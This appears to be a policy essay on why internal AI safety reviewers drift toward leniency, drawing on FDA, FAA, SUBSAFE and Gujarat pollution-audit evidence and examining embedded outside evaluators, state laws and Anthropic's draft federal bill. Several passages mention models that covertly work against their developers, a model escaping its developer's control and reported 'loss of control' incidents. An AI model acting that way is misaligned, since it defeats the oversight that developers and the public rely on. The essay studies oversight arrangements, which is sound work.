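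The three wrote in their open letter that the company's communications had left former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Korbak told the Journal that colleagues had said this to them. These are second-hand reports from people in a dispute with their former employer, though the colleagues would have good reason not to give their names. The case also bears only indirectly on safety review, because the three were researchers and nothing published indicates that they signed off on releases. OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024. Aschenbrenner disputed the accusation.

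### Google moves its responsibility team

An employer can also change a reviewer's incentives by changing her manager. In August 2026, Digitimes' *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of roughly 90 people from Google DeepMind to its global affairs organisation. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), a newsletter's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, describes global affairs as the part of Google that runs lobbying and public policy. The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users.

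Staff told managers that the move out of DeepMind would make them less independent and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products. Two years earlier, in *Building for our AI future* (2024), Google had given nearly the opposite reason for moving Responsible AI teams into DeepMind, which was "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled".

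A team that no longer answers to the people who build Gemini may face smaller penalties for delaying a Gemini launch, which lowers D. But its new managers have to defend Google before governments and the public, and a written finding that a model is dangerous makes that harder. D might therefore stay the same size but come from a different source. The loss of access is a separate problem, because a team that knows less about a model makes more mistakes of both kinds, however independent it is. No public evidence shows that the team's judgements have changed since the move.

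### Anonymous doubts at two companies

In November 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted whether their companies could control their unreleased models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Some employees feared that executives would put profit before safety, and Tom's Hardware adds that these employees thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

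OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too...*. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen its security. That delay has already happened, so it counts for more than the statements about what either company might do.

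We can't infer from the report how common these doubts are. Two dozen people are a small fraction of the staff at two large companies, worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist than contented ones, and it's unclear how many of the sources review models. The report is still some evidence against the idea that everybody at these companies has come to regard the risks as normal. It fits better with staff who still hold a strict view but expect their leaders to overrule it, or who feel safer telling a journalist than speaking up in a meeting.

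### Why a drug agency guards its reputation

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that the agency's authority depends on its reputation among doctors, patients, drug companies, journalists and members of Congress. An agency that they regard as competent and protective gets deference, money and freedom to make its own decisions. Its officials therefore try to avoid the mistakes that would damage this reputation most.

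Approving a dangerous drug is the worst such mistake. The victims can be identified, the approval can be dated, and withdrawing the drug later amounts to a public admission of error. Carpenter therefore treats approval as a decision that is very hard to reverse. In his model, the agency keeps asking for evidence until the harm from further delay exceeds the value of learning more. Blocking a good drug hurts the agency less, because the patients it would have helped usually don't know that it would have helped them. In terms of the rule, H is large and D is small.

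Few reviewers can expect a reward for refusing approval. Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the FDA, was an exception. From 1960, she repeatedly refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because she found the safety evidence inadequate. When doctors in other countries linked it to severe birth defects, she became a national heroine, and President Kennedy gave her a medal in 1962. She was rewarded because other countries had approved the drug, so everyone could see what she had prevented. A reviewer at an AI developer would rarely have such a comparison, unless a rival released a very similar model and it did serious harm.

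Concern for reputation doesn't always make a regulator stricter. In a 2002 study, Carpenter found that the FDA approved drugs faster when the disease had received more press coverage and when a wealthy organisation represented its patients. AIDS activists had put such pressure on the agency in 1988, when they besieged its headquarters to demand quicker access to treatments. The protest made the victims of delay visible, which raised D. Concern for reputation also gives an agency a reason to be slow to withdraw a drug already on sale, if the withdrawal would embarrass it.

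AI developers also care about their reputations, but their audience includes paying customers who notice when a product is late or too restricted. According to Axios, Anthropic updated two of its models in September 2026 partly in response to complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals. Makers of new drugs have impatient customers too, but those customers complain to the manufacturer or to Congress, while an AI developer's customers complain to the reviewer's own employer.

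### Public bodies drift too

A regulator's standard can slip under deadline pressure. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency agreed to act on most applications within fixed periods. Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008 that approvals then clustered in the weeks just before the deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The study as first published estimated that their odds of a safety withdrawal were 5.5 times those of the others, with a margin of error from 1.3 to almost 28.

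FDA staff disputed the data in a letter to the journal. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues returned to the question with richer records and again linked approvals just before the deadline to more withdrawals and severe warnings. Part of this pattern could appear even if reviewers didn't lower their standard, because difficult drugs may take longer to review and turn out worse. But difficulty alone doesn't fully explain it, since the comparison group included drugs that had taken even longer.

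The FDA can meet its deadline by refusing a drug or asking for more data, yet the quality of its approvals still seems to have suffered. A launch date should weaken review standards more, because reviewers can meet it only by approving the release. This applies evidence from one industry to another, but the inference is modest, since OpenAI's executives cited release dates when they answered employees who wanted better monitoring.

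Ties to industry have a less predictable effect. Cooper and Riskind (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, examined votes by the FDA's outside advisers. Members with financial ties to drug companies were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the agency's own narrow definition of a conflict, but less likely to under a broader one. Genevieve Pham-Kanter's 2014 study of the same kind of committee suggests a reason. Members with ties only to the company under review tended to favour its product, while those with ties to several companies, and so also to its competitors, did not.

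Cooper and Riskind found that after an act of Congress effectively excluded members with conflicts of interest, the FDA committees' average expertise dropped sharply and voting for approval increased. The FDA switched to simultaneous voting at about the same time, which makes the increase in approval votes hard to interpret. The raw share of yes votes fell in Newham and Midjord's data, so the increase probably depends on the sample and on what the analysis adjusts for. The drop in expertise is a clearer warning for AI regulation, because a regulator that refused to hire anyone with ties to a developer would have few candidates who understood the models.

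Staff can also be influenced by employers they hope to join. In 2016, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad tracked the FDA's reviewers of cancer and blood drugs and found that 15 of the 26 who had left the agency later worked for or advised the drug industry. That doesn't show that any of them had been lenient. In 2018, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found better evidence of influence among patent examiners, who granted more patents to firms that later hired them and to other firms that might have hired them. The extra patents seemed to be of lower quality, since later inventors cited them less.

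Other evidence suggests that the prospect of a job in industry can make regulators stricter. A 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later left to defend companies had, on average, pursued their cases more aggressively. A lawyer can advertise her skill by winning, but an examiner who refuses an application may only annoy a future employer. The effect on AI regulators may depend partly on whether developers hire former officials for their rigour or for their goodwill.

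A reviewer can hold public authority and still have a company's incentives. During the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), while Boeing paid them and controlled their careers. Investigators for the US House of Representatives later published a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did such work for the FAA. Of those who replied, 39% had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. For these employees, D is much the same as for any other Boeing employee.

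The FAA's own staff didn't reliably correct for this. Barkett and colleagues recount a House investigation's finding that FAA managers had overruled agency engineers who raised concerns. Those managers were civil servants, and Boeing didn't pay their salaries. Barkett and colleagues think that decades of mostly successful collaboration had led the agency to trust Boeing instead of checking its work. Congress had also pressed the FAA for years to delegate more and certify faster, which gave the agency a political incentive to move quickly, much as patient groups did at the FDA.

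### Can a regulator be too strict?

An agency that fears only visible mistakes will block too much. The economist Sam Peltzman argued this in 1973 about a 1962 law that required drug makers to prove that their products worked. The number of new drugs fell by more than half afterwards, and he estimated that patients lost more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. Critics replied that innovation was slowing for other reasons and that many of the missing drugs had been of little value. But his main argument doesn't depend on the estimate, because a death caused by a treatment arriving two years late is as serious as one caused by a bad drug, yet only the death from the bad drug appears in the agency's records.

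The FDA's review deadlines did both harm and good. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster reviews under the fee system had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had cut this gain by no more than about 56,000 years. If those figures are roughly right, the FDA's old pace was too slow, even though the deadlines made some approvals worse. They estimated the benefits from what people paid for drugs, which is only an indirect measure of how much longer people lived.

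Other work suggests that the FDA's standard is too strict for some diseases and too lenient for others. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated in 2019 what chance of approving an ineffective drug would minimise total harm to patients. The conventional limit is 2.5%. They put the best limit at 24% to 28% for pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and had few treatments, and at below 2% for prostate cancer.

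This is a serious objection to copying the FDA, and it partly applies to AI. A delayed model might have found software flaws before criminals did, or sped up medical research, and the loss of those benefits would also be hard to see. However, most people who want a better AI model are customers who already use a slightly worse one and can say what they are missing, so their losses are more likely to be noticed. A bad drug also harms the people who take it, and the agency can withdraw it, whereas the harms that safety frameworks address could fall on thousands of people who never used the model. If releasing a dangerous model is 999 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, the right cut-off for society is a 0.1% chance that the model is dangerous, and a reviewer with a cut-off of 10% is far too lenient. For an ordinary product flaw, the same reviewer might be too strict.

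### Features that matter more than ownership

The 737 MAX shows that reviewers with public authority can still face commercial pressure. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme suggests that an organisation can also review its own products strictly. The Navy orders, operates and certifies its own submarines, but the engineers who judge technical safety do not report to the managers responsible for cost and schedule, and those managers cannot overrule them. The Navy has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since it began the programme in 1963. SUBSAFE is only one case, which writers on safety chose because it succeeded, and the Navy has no rival about to launch first, but the programme's record is hard to reconcile with the view that internal review must fail.

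Penalties alone can't give a reviewer a suitably low cut-off for catastrophic risks, because the worst that an employer can do to her is end her career. If she values that loss at 100, a cut-off of 0.1% requires D, her loss from a mistaken refusal, to be about 0.1. The most useful protections therefore lower D.

Secure tenure is the most direct way to protect reviewers who raise objections. In November 2004 David Graham, an FDA safety officer, told the Senate that his agency could not protect the country from another drug like Vioxx. He kept his job. A company could give its reviewers fixed terms and let only the board remove them, for stated reasons. But a reviewer who can't be dismissed for a careless refusal may also escape the consequences of a careless approval. Public employees don't always have secure tenure either. In 2025 the US government cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA, although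 it said it would spare drug reviewers.

A separate reporting line keeps the person who wants the launch from deciding the reviewer's pay and promotion. Barkett and colleagues recommend that safety staff report through a structure insulated from deployment timelines, and that managers under pressure to ship be unable to override them. They note that NASA's safety engineers answered to the managers who were under pressure to launch. Google's reorganisation shows that it also matters whom the team reports to instead and whether it keeps its access to the models.

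Publishing the reasons for decisions discourages poorly argued approvals and refusals alike. In 2016 Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, approved eteplirsen, a treatment for a fatal muscle disease, although the agency's own reviewers thought the evidence too weak. The FDA published the disagreement, so outsiders could judge both sides and later reviewers could see that the approval had been contested. An AI developer's system card normally gives the company's conclusion without recording who disagreed. The FDA was less open about refusals, and until 2025 it generally kept its rejection letters confidential.

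The eteplirsen approval also went to appeal. Ellis Unger, a senior official who opposed it, took the dispute to the commissioner, who let Woodcock's decision stand. Unger did get a written answer. Barkett and colleagues want AI developers to guarantee something similar by documenting every safety objection, answering it in writing and escalating it outside the chain of managers who want the launch.

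Appeals can also weaken a standard if only one side can use them. A drug company can formally contest an FDA refusal, but nobody has the same incentive to contest an approval. In an AI company, a product team will nearly always appeal when a reviewer blocks its model. If an overruled reviewer can't appeal too, appeals will correct mistaken refusals but not mistaken approvals, and the standard will fall even if every appeal is decided correctly.

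## What outside audits and laws add

An outside reviewer can keep a company's standard from slipping only if her own doesn't slip. She has some advantages over an inside reviewer because she doesn't share the team's history or answer to its managers. But if the company chooses her, pays her and can replace her, she also has reasons to become lenient. The strongest evidence on this comes from pollution audits in western India.

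### Auditors who stopped working for the factory

The state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state's pollution board. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, moved to a new system, while the rest kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central pool, and sent engineers to repeat a sample of their measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

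Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% did, so they caught at most 12% of the violations. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that broke the limit. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by a modest average of about 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

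Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully when the central pool paid them. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements, because all three began together. The accuracy bonus came later, and comparing the two years gives some hint of its effect, but by then auditors had also had a year to learn that the checks were real. A regulator who copied only one part of the package couldn't count on the same result. More checking alone may not be enough. In a related experiment published in 2018, the same economists doubled the number of official inspections at some plants and found little change in average pollution.

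Gujarat's auditors had an easier job than safety reviewers in one respect. They compared instrument readings with a legal limit, so they mainly had to be honest. Safety reviewers have to judge whether safeguards are good enough, so their standards can drift even when they are honest. The experiment is strong evidence that auditors mislead when the audited firm chooses and pays them, but much weaker evidence that independent reviewers would keep a standard from drifting when it depends on judgement. The pollution board could also close a plant or cut off its electricity, which probably explains why honest reports led to cleaner air.

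### Who chooses, who pays and who can say no

The same questions apply to the outside checks on AI developers at the end of 2026. The table covers the main ones.

| Arrangement | Outside check | Who sets the standard | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | None required, but developers must describe any they use | The developer | Nobody in advance; the state can seek penalties after a breach |
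| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | None required | The developer | As in California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Independent audit every year from 2028 | Mostly the developer | As in California |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can test a model itself or appoint experts | The Act, a code of practice and the developer | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Auditors or evaluators whom the company chooses | The company | The company |
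| Anthropic's agreement with METR | Six evaluators inside the company | METR forms its own view of the risk | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's pilot | Four outside groups with limited access | The assessors, within an agreed scope | OpenAI |

The three American states require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, considers independent audits the main difference between the Illinois law and the other two. New York's legislature first voted to ban the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the ban. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, found a wider pattern in which the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

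The European Commission comes closest to the Gujarat arrangement, because it can choose its own experts and the developer doesn't pay them. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and take a model off the European market. However, developers don't need its approval before a release, and it's doubtful that its powers cover a model that an American company uses only internally. The Commission doesn't appear to have withdrawn a model yet.

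Outside experts don't help much if they can't delay a release. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with developers. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards, but the institute couldn't properly verify the final version. OpenAI released the model anyway. The fix may well have worked, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim that it did.

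### What became of the promises

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Later that month both companies signed the White House accord, which is voluntary.

Anthropic has so far gone further. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, six METR staff now have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to those redactions without revealing what they cover.

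Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, which is reviewing one chapter of a Risk Report, needs approval to publish. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI first sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

OpenAI announced its own arrangement on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each group will do. METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a research non-profit, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will analyse them during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, will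 check whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch such behaviour. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that it will send six people for four months with "scoped rules of access", and that OpenAI has agreed to let it explain publicly what limited its work.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that access limited to particular projects isn't what Altman promised. OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under the accord and didn't mention Altman's promise. A first phase may be smaller than the final arrangement, but if the pilot becomes permanent, OpenAI will have replaced that promise with a weaker one without announcing the change.

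The developers still choose their evaluators, but they don't always pay them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no money from AI companies and relies on donors and public bodies. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, and that there is no settled system for funding it. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

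Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines independent evaluators as those that hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it makes money by helping clients use Claude, so a damning report would be awkward for both companies.

A common safeguard is to ban fees that depend on the findings, but a harsh report can still lose the evaluator future contracts. Suppose an evaluator expects future work from a developer to be worth $20 million, and a harsh report would cut the chance of getting it from 90% to 60%. The report would then cost the evaluator $6 million on average, even if the current fee were fixed. Assigning evaluators at random removes this cost because the developer no longer awards the work.

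Random assignment needs a pool of qualified evaluators, though, and METR already appears on both companies' lists. Working for several developers makes an evaluator less dependent on any one of them, but it can also reduce the evaluator's access. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture partly because its evaluators may also work for competitors.

### When the law enforces the company's own rules

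SB 53 requires a large developer to write its own safety framework and follow it. Gallagher argues that this lets a company satisfy the law by promising less. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. In her reading, the legal document sets out tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. An auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed it would probably find that it had, but would learn very little.

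When Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025, it said the framework would meet the requirements of SB 53 and other laws. It said the Responsible Scaling Policy would describe what the company considers best practice, even where this goes beyond the law or differs from it.

That division is reasonable if legal penalties would otherwise make companies cautious about what they promise. Anthropic admitted missing an evaluation deadline by three days. If that deadline had been legally binding, the delay could have broken the law, and a sensible lawyer would advise the company to drop the deadline or make it vaguer. But accepting this argument also means accepting Gallagher's main point, because it leaves detailed promises as the easiest for a company to break.

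SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Even if Anthropic had used the Responsible Scaling Policy as its legal framework, it could still have dropped its promise to pause in the February 2026 rewrite. Because it used a separate document, the public lost the ability to enforce the policy's detailed rules between revisions.

The law can therefore limit drift, even though it doesn't stop a company from lowering its standard. If reviewers depart from the written framework, the company must make them follow it again or openly change the text. This works only where the text is precise. Gallagher writes that when OpenAI and its critics disagreed over whether the rules covered GPT-5.3-Codex, no independent body could settle the dispute before the release.

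She also thinks the penalties are too small. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which equaled about 26 minutes of Anthropic's sales at the $20 billion annual revenue she gives. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a federal draft with fines of up to $1 million a day, which would at least grow while a violation continued. But Anthropic kept its detailed promises out of the legal document, which suggests that fines aren't its only concern. A court finding that a company broke a safety law could drive away customers and invite further lawsuits. ITPro reports that California has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents. The outcome of that case may show developers how seriously they need to take the state more than the size of the fines does.

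### Who may halt a developer?

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been privately showing members of Congress a draft federal bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk before it could block a model. The risk would have to be that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would be the only part of the federal government that could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order.

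Wiblin adds that the judge would decide without deferring to the department, which would have to prove that no milder measure would work. An order would expire after 45 days, and the department would have to prove its case again for each renewal. To keep a model shut down for a year, the government would need nine orders in a row. If it had a 90% chance of winning each one and the outcomes were independent, it would have only a 39% chance of winning all nine. But a judge who has granted one order would probably grant the next on the same facts, so the government's real odds should be better.

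Wiblin mainly objects that the power to halt a model would be too hard to use. He isn't sure that a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would count as imminent. Requiring imminence sets a very lenient cut-off for catastrophes, even though a small probability of one can justify delay. The draft also lists the states' power to halt a dangerous model among the things that federal law might override. That clause isn't connected to the part of the bill that would override state law, so as written the states would keep the power, but Wiblin suspects that the drafters meant to remove it. He would let state attorneys general petition the court too, so that one official's inaction couldn't leave a dangerous model running.

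Anthropic has some reason to fear a government power to halt AI that is too easy to use. In June, the US government used export controls to force the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, and the company has been in conflict with the Trump administration for much of the year. Wiblin accepts that hostile officials could use a broad power to extract political concessions. A judge would protect Anthropic against that. It is also normal to require the government to prove danger before it stops a lawful business. But if reviewers inside a company have already become lenient, this rule leaves outsiders to prove that a model is unsafe, much as the cautious engineers had to before the Challenger launch.

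Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was less critical, calling the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the House bill would also let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

Within days of the leak, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). By Wiblin's account, it at first offered only to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate whether models have kill switches. Amodei went further in a new essay on 30 November. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains that he wants the government to be able to block training or deployment when a model's capabilities pass certain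 limits and its safeguards have not improved to match. Federal law would set a minimum, and states could adopt stricter rules.

This answers much of the criticism, because a capability limit can apply before harm is imminent. It is still an outline rather than a bill, and whether it becomes law depends on Congress. Democrats will hold both houses from January, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They have largely resisted overriding state AI laws, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

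### A separate board for standards

Someone else could write the rules if developers write weak ones and legislators can't write good technical ones. Gallagher's model is American accounting, where the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private non-profit overseen by a federal regulator, writes the rules by which auditors judge companies. Since 2002 public companies have funded the board through a compulsory fee, so a company can't threaten to withdraw its money. The fee is similar to Gujarat's central pool, except that it pays the people who write the standard.

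*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim et al., 2025) argues that publishing more audit standards can do harm, because many of them will be inconsistent, ignored or soon out of date. It calls for a permanent board that keeps revising both the standards and the methods auditors use.

According to Gallagher, the policy writer Dean Ball has defended SB 53's lack of detail by arguing that AI changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. He has a point about tests. Within a few years, Anthropic's automated tests of research ability could no longer rule out danger, so a law that named them would now require a useless check.

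But only the tests in a standard have to change that quickly. Better tests increase a panel's sensitivity, while the level of acceptable risk needn't change with each new model. A board could revise its tests every few months and keep that level fixed until it publishes reasons for changing it. In practice the two are hard to separate, because somebody has to decide which result on a new test corresponds to the old level of risk. If the board made this decision a little more leniently each time, its standard would still drift toward accepting more risk.

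Political pressure can also sway a board, as it did twice with the accounting board, though both changes were at least public. In 1994 the board dropped a plan to make companies count share options as an expense after businesses and the Senate objected, and it did not impose the rule until 2004. In 2009 it relaxed its rules on valuing distressed assets within three weeks of a hostile hearing in Congress.

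Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a more competitive system in which the government sets the required outcome and licenses private bodies to find ways to achieve it. This should keep methods up to date. But if developers could choose their licensed body, the most lenient might win the most business, so the government would have to check the bodies' results, much as the Gujarat researchers repeated the auditors' measurements.

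### When the evaluator becomes a colleague

Embedded evaluators know more than visiting ones, but they spend their days with the people they assess. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. Evaluators need this openness to learn what isn't in the documents, though it also exposes them to the shared precedents and everyday reassurances that can shift an employee's standard.

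Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. The comparison is also less reassuring than it sounds. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine its failures. He found that some of its examiners had become too deferential to the banks where they worked, even though the banks neither chose nor paid them, and that its staff were reluctant to voice disagreement.

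The averaging model illustrates how such deference could weaken an evaluator's influence. In the earlier example, nine reviewers had slipped to accepting risk scores of up to 50, and one colleague who stayed at 20 brought them back to about 41. Suppose this colleague is now an embedded evaluator who takes half of her standard from the people around her, and nine-tenths of that half from the company's reviewers. She ends up accepting scores of up to about 32, and the reviewers settle near 45, so her presence lowers their limit by about five points instead of nine. Her published verdicts also become more lenient, so outsiders lose part of their independent check.

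These numbers are invented, and METR has several protections. It doesn't depend on any AI company for money, it can publish without Anthropic's approval, and the team's six members can support one another in a disagreement. One precaution may work against METR, however. Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the embedded team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it separates the team from the colleagues best placed to notice if its judgement changes.

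A short posting, such as Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI, gives staff less time to absorb the company's habits but also less time to find its weaknesses. METR could instead rotate a few people at a time and have others, who had never worked at Anthropic, judge a redacted version of the same evidence. If the embedded team became steadily more lenient than the outsiders, it might have learned something reassuring that the redacted version left out. The team could say what that was, and the outsiders could judge whether it justified the difference.
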